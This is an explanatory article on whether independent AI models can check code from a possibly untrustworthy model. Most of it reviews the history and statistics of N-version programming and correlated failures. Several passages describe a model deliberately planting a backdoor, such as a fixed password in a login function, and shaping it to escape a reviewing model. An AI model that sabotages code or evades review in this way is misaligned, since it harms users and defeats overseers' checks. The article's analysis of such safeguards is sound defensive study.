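# Using several independent models to check code written by a model that may not be trustworthy

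## What it means for one model to check another's code

Cross-checking is a proposed safeguard for software written by an AI model. A second model either reads the program to look for flaws or writes its own version for comparison. Proponents expect different models to have different blind spots, so that the second model will expose flaws in the first one's work. From the late 1970s, software engineers expected the same of human programmers, but the best-known test of the idea, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, contradicted it. The question has returned because AI models now write a large share of new software, and because some tests have raised concerns that a model might put a flaw into its code on purpose.

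### More code than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main copy of a program. In this inspection, called code review, reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and somebody accepts or rejects the result. AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools) wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*). Anthropic's model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and the company says that nobody keeps a complete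 mental model of that codebase (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026).

Human review could keep pace when senior engineers read code faster than junior engineers wrote it, as Osmani pointed out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), but agents have ended that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers until April 2026 at a mid-sized software company that had set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden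 drop in quality. But developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, so the reversal rate does not capture hidden flaws that have done no harm yet.

Human reading also seems to limit what reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, which the researchers attribute to human bottlenecks. The obvious remedy is to have AI review the code, and many organisations have begun doing so. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI review. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. This is same-model review, as distinct from cross-model review, in which a different model reads the code.

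It is unclear whether AI review relieves the pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. Overloaded developers may be the ones who turn to AI review, so the result does not prove that the tools are useless. Organizations also disagree about whether humans should review code at all. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, which leaves models as the only reviewers. The guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every change.

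### Review and regeneration

For example, a first model might write a small function that decides whether to let a user log in. The specification, the written statement of what the function must do, has two rules. The function must accept a user if the account exists, the password is right and the account is not locked. It must lock an account after five wrong passwords in a row. The model miscounts, so its function locks an account only after the sixth wrong password.

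In review, a second model reads the function and the specification and reports what it finds. A good reviewer would point to the line with the counter and explain that it allows one guess too many. A reviewer's findings can concern any line, including lines that no test runs, but they are opinions, and somebody still has to decide whether they are correct.

In regeneration, the second model receives only the specification and writes its own login function. A test program then gives both functions the same inputs. When the test enters five wrong passwords and then the right one, the second function refuses the login and the first accepts it. At least one function must be wrong on that input, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A reviewer that reads "six" in the first model's code might wrongly conclude that the specification meant six. Regeneration prevents this mistake because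 the second model never sees that code. However, reviewers and regenerating models both rely on the same specification as the first model, so a misleading sentence in it can mislead all of them.

N-version programming means running several separately written programs, called versions, side by side and taking the output that the majority agree on. Writing every program several times was so expensive that the method stayed largely within safety-critical systems, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* recounts. Language models have now removed much of that expense. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave one specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, then ran a million random inputs through the programs that passed a first screening.

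### Accidental faults and backdoors

The miscounted lock is a fault, meaning a flaw in the program's text. It causes a failure, meaning a wrong result, only on some inputs. A user who types the right password on the first attempt will never see the failure. When two or more versions fail on the same input, that is a coincident failure.

Accidental faults tend to occur where the task is hard, such as when code must count up to a limit or an instruction is vague. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, errors were concentrated in a few difficult geometric rules, and an ambiguous rule about angles led some programs to disagree with the reference program used as the answer key. Because the difficulty lies in the task, two unconnected models can make mistakes in the same place.

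A backdoor is code that someone adds deliberately to make a program misbehave under conditions they choose. In the login function, it might be a line that accepts one fixed password for every account. Nothing in the task makes that line likely, and the author's goal determines where it goes.

In regeneration, a second model writes the function from the specification. It has no reason to invent the same secret password, so its version should lack the backdoor, unless some common cause has corrupted both models. But comparing the two versions exposes a difference only on inputs that somebody tries. If the password is a random string of twelve letters and digits, a million random guesses of that length would hit it with a probability of about three in ten quadrillion. Random tests that resemble ordinary use can give a fair idea of how often an accidental fault will affect ordinary users, but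 they are almost no help in estimating the danger from a backdoor, because an attacker picks the input. Running both versions side by side in daily operation can expose the backdoor, since an intruder must at some point type the password, and the two versions will then disagree.

A reviewer can find a flaw without knowing the secret input that triggers it, because the flawed line is in the code it reads. But a model that inserts a flaw on purpose can design it to escape the reviewer's notice, so a reviewer's record on ordinary bugs may overstate how well it detects sabotage.

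### What independence would buy

The arithmetic behind cross-checking depends on failure independence. Two versions fail independently if knowing that one of them fails on an input tells an observer nothing about whether the other does. The same idea carries over to reviewers, with "misses this flaw" in place of "fails on this input". For any two checkers,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

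Suppose each checker misses 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the second checker also misses 10% of the flaws that got past the first, so together they miss 1% of all flaws. If the second misses half of the flaws that got past the first, together they miss 5%. If both miss exactly the same flaws, together they miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Two checkers that never miss the same flaw would do better than independent ones, because together they would catch every flaw even though each misses 10% alone.

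Each checker's individual score is the same in all of these cases, so a table of how well single models find bugs cannot show how many a pair would catch. To measure that, someone has to give both models the same code and count the flaws that both miss. If the models' misses were independent, both would overlook about 10 of 1,000 flaws. A count of 50 would mean that the second checker adds far less than its own score suggests.

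### Voting, flagging and false alarms

An operator can use several versions of the code in two ways. Majority voting takes the answer that most versions give, so if two of three login functions refuse a user and one accepts, the system refuses. Flagging on disagreement sends any case where the versions differ to a person. Voting needs at least three versions to break a tie, but it keeps a service running without anyone's attention. Flagging works with two versions, but it takes a person's time.

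Shared mistakes hurt voting more than they hurt flagging disagreements. Suppose each of three versions gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of inputs, because at least two versions are wrong together that often. Flagging lets a wrong answer through only when all three are wrong together, which happens on 0.1% of inputs. If two versions share a fault, they outvote the third when it is right, whereas flagging would bring the case to a person's attention.

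Every such rule trades misses, which are flaws the checker fails to report, against false positives, which are sound code it flags as faulty or malicious. Regeneration can produce false positives even when no model has made a mistake. For example, if the specification leaves open whether "Alice" and "alice" are the same username, two sound login functions may give different results.

An invented example illustrates the size of the trade-off. Of 10,100 functions, 100 contain a flaw, and each reviewer misses 10% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. If both misses and false positives are independent between reviewers, the averages are as follows.

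| Rule for raising an alarm | Flawed functions caught, out of 100 | Sound functions flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags | 90 | 500 |
| Either of two reviewers flags | 99 | 975 |
| Both of two reviewers flag | 81 | 25 |
| At least two of three reviewers flag | 97.2 | 72.5 |

Flagging code when either of two reviewers objects catches nearly every flaw, but about nine in ten alarms are false. Requiring both to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses nearly twice as many flaws as a single reviewer would. Requiring two votes out of three looks like a good compromise only because the table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, every rule in the table catches 90 flaws and raises 500 false alarms, the same as a single reviewer.

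False alarms matter because they use up human attention, and models are used to check code because that attention is scarce. In the survey that Kerner describes, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. A rule that doubles the number of alarms roughly doubles the work of verifying them.

### Where the diversity might come from

Two models may make different mistakes if separate companies developed them with different methods and priorities, if they learned from different collections of text and code, or if they have different base models, the large networks that developers train first and then adapt into products. None of these differences proves that the two models fail independently.

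Developers at different companies can train on much of the same public code, and a mistake that is common in that code can reach all of their models. One company's model may also descend from another's, or share an ancestor with it. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the factors that could confound their comparison. Product names are an even weaker guide to whether two models are independent. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which Constantin describes in *GitHub Universe* (2026), selects a model or a mix of models for each step of a coding task. Two tools with different names may therefore use the same model, and one tool may use several.

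The value of a second model therefore depends on whether the accidental mistakes of different models, or of different programmers before them, coincide more often than independence predicts, and on whether a different model catches a flaw that somebody put in deliberately. The answer to the first question does not settle the second. Even if accidental mistakes are independent, the second model could miss a backdoor, which need not lie where the task is hard. It could also catch a backdoor even if accidental mistakes often coincide, since two models that miscount login attempts in the same way may still not share a secret password.

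## The Knight–Leveson experiment: 27 programs written separately

Engineers used majority voting with copies of hardware before they tried it with software. If one of three identical circuits wears out, the other two outvote it. Three copies of one program would all contain the same faults, so in 1975 Algirdas Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began work on a method in which separate programmers write each version. He and Liming Chen described it in 1977 and 1978 under the name N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea back to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner recommended giving a calculation to "separate and independent computers", then the word for people who did calculations, to check it.

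Chen and Avizienis conjectured that programmers who worked separately would seldom put identical faults into their programs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) lists several practical benefits that others hoped would follow. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and testers could compare the outputs of two versions instead of working out the right answers themselves. Someone had also suggested getting versions from hobbyists by mail order. By then the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two controlling signals around Gothenburg. When the two programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the railway's signals turned red.

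These hopes depended on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, a fault that makes two of them fail together on just one input in 10,000 makes the vote fail more than thirty times as often as independence predicts. Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers tend to make the same mistakes even when they work apart, for example in handling boundary cases. Earlier experiments could not show whether they were right. In two of them, the researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they would have missed any error that the versions shared.

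### One specification, 27 programmers

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and decides whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. It first checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the conditions in pairs, following rules in the input, and unlocks the launch only if all the relevant combinations hold.

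The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a three-version experiment. That experiment revealed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before their students saw it. They wanted to make sure that any shared mistakes came from the programmers and not from a misleading text.

All the students wrote in Pascal and chose their own working methods. They could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. They logged an average of about 48 hours reading the specification, designing the program and debugging it.

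Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated different inputs for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them and made the accepted programs look more diverse than they were.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results: a table of 15 by 15, a list of 15 and the launch decision. The researchers compared these with the output of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests in the earlier experiment. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed or if the program crashed. They could not have detected a fault shared by the reference program and all 27 versions, but finding one would only have strengthened the case against independence.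 Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of use.

### Ten times the expected number of coincident failures

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and even the worst was right on 99%. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

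But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343 and four on 242. Between five and eight failed on the other 119.

Some coincidences would occur even among independent programs, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the individual versions. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

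P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one version fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, one for each version, and each term is the chance that this version fails while the other 26 succeed. The chance that two or more fail is whatever remains:

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the observed failure rates, this comes to about 126 in a million. The test statistic z measures how far the observed count K lies from the expected count, in standard deviations. For n inputs, and writing P for P(two or more),

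z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) ≈ (1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100.5.

Knight and Leveson report a test statistic of 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Coincident failures were ten times as common as expected if the programs failed independently, and the gap widens for larger groups of programs failing together. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one such input.

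Knight and Leveson counted the coincident failures between Virginia and Irvine programs to check whether students at the same university had simply learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed 71 times, each time together with two Irvine versions. In their preliminary analysis, they found that every common fault involved programs from both universities.

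How strongly failures were correlated varied widely between pairs of programs. Version 22, which failed far more often than any other, and Virginia's version 3 both failed on 52 inputs, when about 22 shared failures would be expected if they failed independently. That excess is mild compared with the one for versions 8 and 20. Two of the 27 programs picked at random might have checked each other well, or one might have been useless as a check on the other.

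Voting still helped. The published counts imply that an average single version failed on 702 inputs in a million, while an average group of three would have had a failing majority on about 37, nineteen times fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about one in a million, more than 600 times fewer than for a single version. An average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 under independence. Flagging disagreements between two versions would therefore have let through at most about 13 wrong results per million inputs.

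### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Those that appeared in only one were often slips. For example, one programmer had to pass the coordinates of three points, numbered i, j and k, to a function. The programmer typed i instead of j in the fourth value, so the function received point j with point i's y-coordinate. This slip made the program fail 1,297 times. Nothing in the task makes the slip likely, so another programmer would have no special reason to repeat it.

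The shared faults were subtler. Some conditions require the program to compare two angles, and four students compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because two different angles between 0 and 180 degrees never have the same cosine. But computers round numbers, and all the students had to use a supplied comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Near zero, the cosine hardly changes. The cosine of 0.001 radians is 0.9999995, and the cosine of zero is 1. A comparison that ignores differences below one part in a million would distinguish the two angles but not their cosines. The four programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases like this.

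The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programmers can make the same mistake without their programs often failing together, because the rest of each program affects which inputs expose the mistake.

The other shared fault that Knight and Leveson describe is in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it lies between the other two. More than one programmer checked for zero and forgot 180. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases too. Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the missing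 case to a poor understanding of geometry. They do not think the specification caused either.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults more fully in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but that apparently different errors also led to correlated failures. Certain unusual inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution at once, so two programs could fail on the same input because of mistakes in different places. They concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have reduced these failures much.

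These failure regions could be tiny. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes maps that Knight and Paul Ammann made by taking a failing input and varying two of its coordinates while holding the rest fixed. Within the regions they mapped, the program failed at every point they tried. They could map one region in steps of 0.2 units, but another required steps of a millionth of a unit. A random test of 200 inputs is unlikely to include one from a region that small.

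In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) points to another cause in the task itself. Many of the launch conditions hold if any group of echoes satisfies them. When a program misjudges one group, the error has no effect if another group satisfies the condition. The error shows only on inputs where no other group does, and those inputs are the same for every version. Failures can therefore coincide even if the underlying errors are independent. Bishop estimates that this could make two versions fail together ten or a hundred times as often as independence predicts, and he suggests that the missile problem may be close to a worst case. But versions 8 and 20 failed together about a thousand times as often as independence predicts, so an effect of that size could not by itself explain their coincident failures.

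### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson formally concluded that independence did not hold for this particular problem. They wrote that the result might or might not extend to other programs, and that it applied to small pieces of a large system, since even their longest program had about 1,000 lines. They argued that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not conclude that it fails or that nobody should use it. They said an operator might still reach a required level of reliability by running more versions and using a model that allows for coincident errors, such as the one Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published in 1985.

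They also recommended delaying use of the method in crucial systems until there was more evidence. They later limited this advice to systems whose designers had assumed independence when calculating reliability. Aircraft and railways were already using the method, so even the limited advice was unwelcome to the method's proponents.

### The dispute with Avizienis and his students

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

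Avizienis considered N-version programming a strict process, with written rules to keep the teams apart and a protocol for every message. He wrote that the 1986 results measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition, that they had isolated the students and handled questions just as UCLA did, and that some of the students were 3,000 miles apart. They thought UCLA's approach left less room for diversity because its specification for a flight-control program ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, whereas theirs stated only what the program had to do.

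Later results partly support Avizienis. Bishop describes a flight-control experiment that Lyu reported in 1993, using a refined form of the UCLA process. After two rounds of acceptance testing, the programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, compared with about 3 in the Knight–Leveson programs, and no similar fault appeared in more than two of the twelve versions. The stricter process and heavier testing evidently produced better programs, but it is less clear that they made failures more independent. After the first round of testing, voting among three of Lyu's versions reduced failures about thirteenfold on average, or 58-fold if the voting system could also correct a failed version. Voting reduced failures nineteenfold for the Knight–Leveson programs without that correction, though on a different task.

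The students' inexperience was a fair concern, since 21 of the 27 had worked as programmers for less than a year outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA had used students too, and doubted that paying UCLA's students or having them work over the summer made any difference. They also cited an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose faults caused failures that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none, though this was only one case. They thought professionals might make fewer random errors, which could leave a larger proportion of shared ones, but nobody had tested this.

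Joseph called a 200-case acceptance test completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were inadequate for such software and said they had never claimed otherwise. The students had tested their own programs beforehand, and the acceptance test served only to confirm that the programs were fit for the experiment. This reply is somewhat at odds with the 1986 paper, which defended the 200 cases as a realistic amount of testing for a program of this kind. Their better argument was that more testing might not have helped. In a study of eight other programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

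Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a system of several versions as failing whenever a majority of the versions failed. Joseph argued that such a system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar errors, because otherwise the voter finds no majority for any answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. The better definition depends on the use. A railway can turn its signals red when programs disagree, but an aircraft may need an answer during a landing. The choice made no difference in this experiment. When the researchers reran the vote on each of the 241 results separately, as a critic had suggested, they got the same figures. Each result is either true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same result must agree.

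The critics said, finally, that their own experiments had turned out differently. In the UCLA flight-control study, Avizienis and Lyu had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, so the relevant count is of coincident failures, and the UCLA researchers had not published one. They set the published figures side by side:

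| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions voting | Were failures independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| Chen | 7 | 32 | Not reported | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
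| UCLA flight control | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |

The comparison refutes the criticism that the 27 programs were unusually poor. It is less informative about voting, because the tasks and inputs differed. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly may have chosen his 100 inputs to be difficult.

### Repeating the result

Avizienis objected even to the word "experiment", arguing that it implies a procedure others can repeat. Knight and Leveson had published their procedure and specification, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used that specification again in 2026 for programs written by language models, as Shape of Code recounts. An earlier confirmation came from a different task. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that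 sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified for NASA. According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group reached the same conclusion they had, using programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the paper, but so did Knight, which makes the confirmation somewhat less independent.

How much voting helped in the NASA study is uncertain. The failure rates in the reply imply a thirtyfold improvement, but Bishop reports a statistically unbiased estimate of only fourfold. The benefit also varied widely between groups of three programs. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the possible groups masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. Most of the trouble came from near-identical faults, which arose when programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. But two dissimilar faults also produced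 many coincident failures. Both were in the part of the program that detects broken sensors, and both tended to cause errors when a sensor's status changed.

All of these experiments studied accidental faults, and nobody planted a flaw in any of the 27 missile programs. Avizienis claimed that N-version programming also protects against malicious code, because an attacker would have difficulty inserting the same flaw into a majority of the separately written versions. He mentioned a recently completed study of the question but gave no test results.

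## Why separately written programs fail together, and whether the reasoning covers sabotage

Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, but their programs still failed together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already proved that even programs written in complete isolation will tend to fail together if programmers are more likely to make mistakes on some inputs than on others.

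### Some inputs are harder than others

The model starts from an imaginary population of all the programs people might write to a given specification. Commissioning a version amounts to drawing one program from this population at random. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of the population that fails on x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function.

Now draw two versions separately. On any particular input x, the first fails with probability θ(x), and so does the second. The draws are unrelated, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often this happens in use, average over all inputs, giving each one a weight according to how often it occurs. If X is an input that arrives at random and E is the average,

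P(one version fails) = E[θ(X)]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The squared average is the value we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance, Var, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that ever occurs is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million. In the model, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

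The reason is that a failure is a clue about the input. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, and on those the second version fails a tenth of the time. In general,

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = E[θ(X)] + Var(θ(X)) / E[θ(X)],

which comes to 0.1 in the example, compared with 0.001 for an input about which nothing is known.

Eckhardt and Lee compare separately written programs to two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails on 26% of tosses, instead of the 25% expected if the results were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

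Programs can therefore be reliable without failing independently. In the example, each version is right 99.9% of the time. If the same failure rate were spread evenly, with a difficulty of 0.001 on every input, two versions would fail together on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee thought failures were unlikely to be spread this evenly in most applications, and an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about thirty times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

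More direct support for the premise comes from two groups of programmers who attempted the same task 17 years apart. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same aerospace program in 2002 that NASA's four-university study had used in 1985. The Hong Kong teams worked in a different programming language and from a corrected specification, but some of the same faults recurred. For example, the program had to trim each sensor reading to 12 bits, and four Hong Kong teams left this step out, as eleven NASA teams had. The most common fault, found in 13 of the 34 versions, was in the display code, a comparatively simple part that the researchers think programmers tended to overlook. "Difficulty" in the model therefore covers anything that many people get wrong, even if they do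 so because it looks easy.

### What the model implies for voting

With three versions, a majority is wrong on input x with probability 3θ(x)²(1 − θ(x)) + θ(x)³. In the example this is 0.028 on the hard inputs, so the vote fails on 0.00028 of all inputs. A single version fails between three and four times as often. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than 300 times as often as the vote.

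Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and a tenth of versions fail on the hardest ones. A single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but takes seventeen under the model. Eckhardt and Lee made up the difficulty values because nobody had yet measured any, so the figures show how large the error from assuming independence can be, not how large it usually is.

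Voting can also make a system less reliable. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, a single version has a 60% chance of failing, and a majority vote of three has a 65% chance. As more versions vote, the failure rate on that input approaches 100%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reliability peaks at seven versions and falls as more are added. But if at least half of programmers get each input right, voting is on average more reliable than a single version.

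The qualification "on average" matters. Two particular versions may never fail on the same input, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that this would no more refute the model than two heads in a row would prove a coin biased. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a good average also guarantees nothing about the pair an operator actually has. The operator can't look up how difficult each input is, because measuring θ(x) for even one input would take many separately written programs. That leaves testing the pair itself. To be 99% confident that both programs fail together on no more than one input in 10,000, a tester needs about 46,000 realistic tests without a joint failure. A single program would need just as many tests without a failure to support the same claim about itself.

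### Two methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for different development methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, because people who work differently may stumble in different places. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B,

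P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts.

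The earlier example shows how different the methods must be. Suppose that under each method 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0, but the hard inputs may differ between the two methods.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard under B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| One in 100 | 1 |
| None | 0 |

If the methods failed independently, they would fail together on one input in a million. To match that rate, they could share only one in a hundred of their hard inputs. But a 50% overlap would still halve the number of joint failures compared with complete overlap, so using different methods can be worthwhile long before their failures are independent.

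Littlewood and Miller also studied how to divide several versions among a few equally good methods when the system works as long as any one version does. A reactor's emergency shutdown can work this way, if each version can order the shutdown by itself. The best plan is to spread the versions as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

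This advice does not carry over to majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that it is possible to construct three equally reliable methods for which a vote among versions from all three does worse than a vote among versions from one. They add that if B's programs fail often enough, a pair from A and B will do worse than two programs from A, even though A and B have different weaknesses.

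### Does better than independence happen in practice?

According to a review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from two sets of data. It was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in data from another experiment, in which Knight and Paul Ammann deliberately put errors into programs to study error seeding. The review calls the second case "rather a contrived one". The calculation also needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any real project would have.

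Bishop describes a clearer mechanism from a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and counted how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs caused joint failures far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In the pairs with strongly negative correlation, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they could never both make the same output wrong. Negative correlation can therefore arise without anyone arranging it, but this result concerns selected pairs of faults, not whole programs or methods.

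In the Hong Kong programs, how often two versions failed together depended heavily on the pair. Cai and colleagues ran all 34 versions on 100,000 random inputs after acceptance testing, and only four failed, one of them just twice. For the other three, the published counts imply the following.

| Pair of versions | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
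| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |

Versions 22 and 29 made an excellent pair because version 29 failed only in exceptional operating conditions and version 22 almost always failed in ordinary ones. Version 34 was the worst written, and its programmers had typed in some intermediate results for a particular test case instead of calculating them. Overall, the three pairs failed jointly about as often as they would if their failures were independent. But this is a tiny sample from a single course, and nobody could have known beforehand which versions would complement each other.

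Littlewood and colleagues note that the same equation also describes two methods of finding faults, if θ now stands for the chance that a method misses a given fault. The most encouraging result for code review is that different fault-finding procedures did better together in experiments than independence would predict (cited in Littlewood and Strigini, *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, 2004). Two procedures that miss different faults may be easier to find than two groups of programmers with different weaknesses, since a procedure's designer has some idea of which faults it looks for.

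### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of extra versions, but extra versions may still be worthwhile. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

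Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that failures correlate, and compared spending the same effort on three programs of ordinary quality that vote with spending it on one program as good as the state of the art allows. The three programs are more reliable if voting reduces failures by a larger factor than the best development methods do.

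An experiment with professional programmers, reported by Anderson and colleagues in 1985, gives some support for this. A second version, written to commercial standards, masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Two versions may cost twice as much as one, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that getting the same improvement from a single version could cost even more, because each further round of testing finds fewer and rarer faults.

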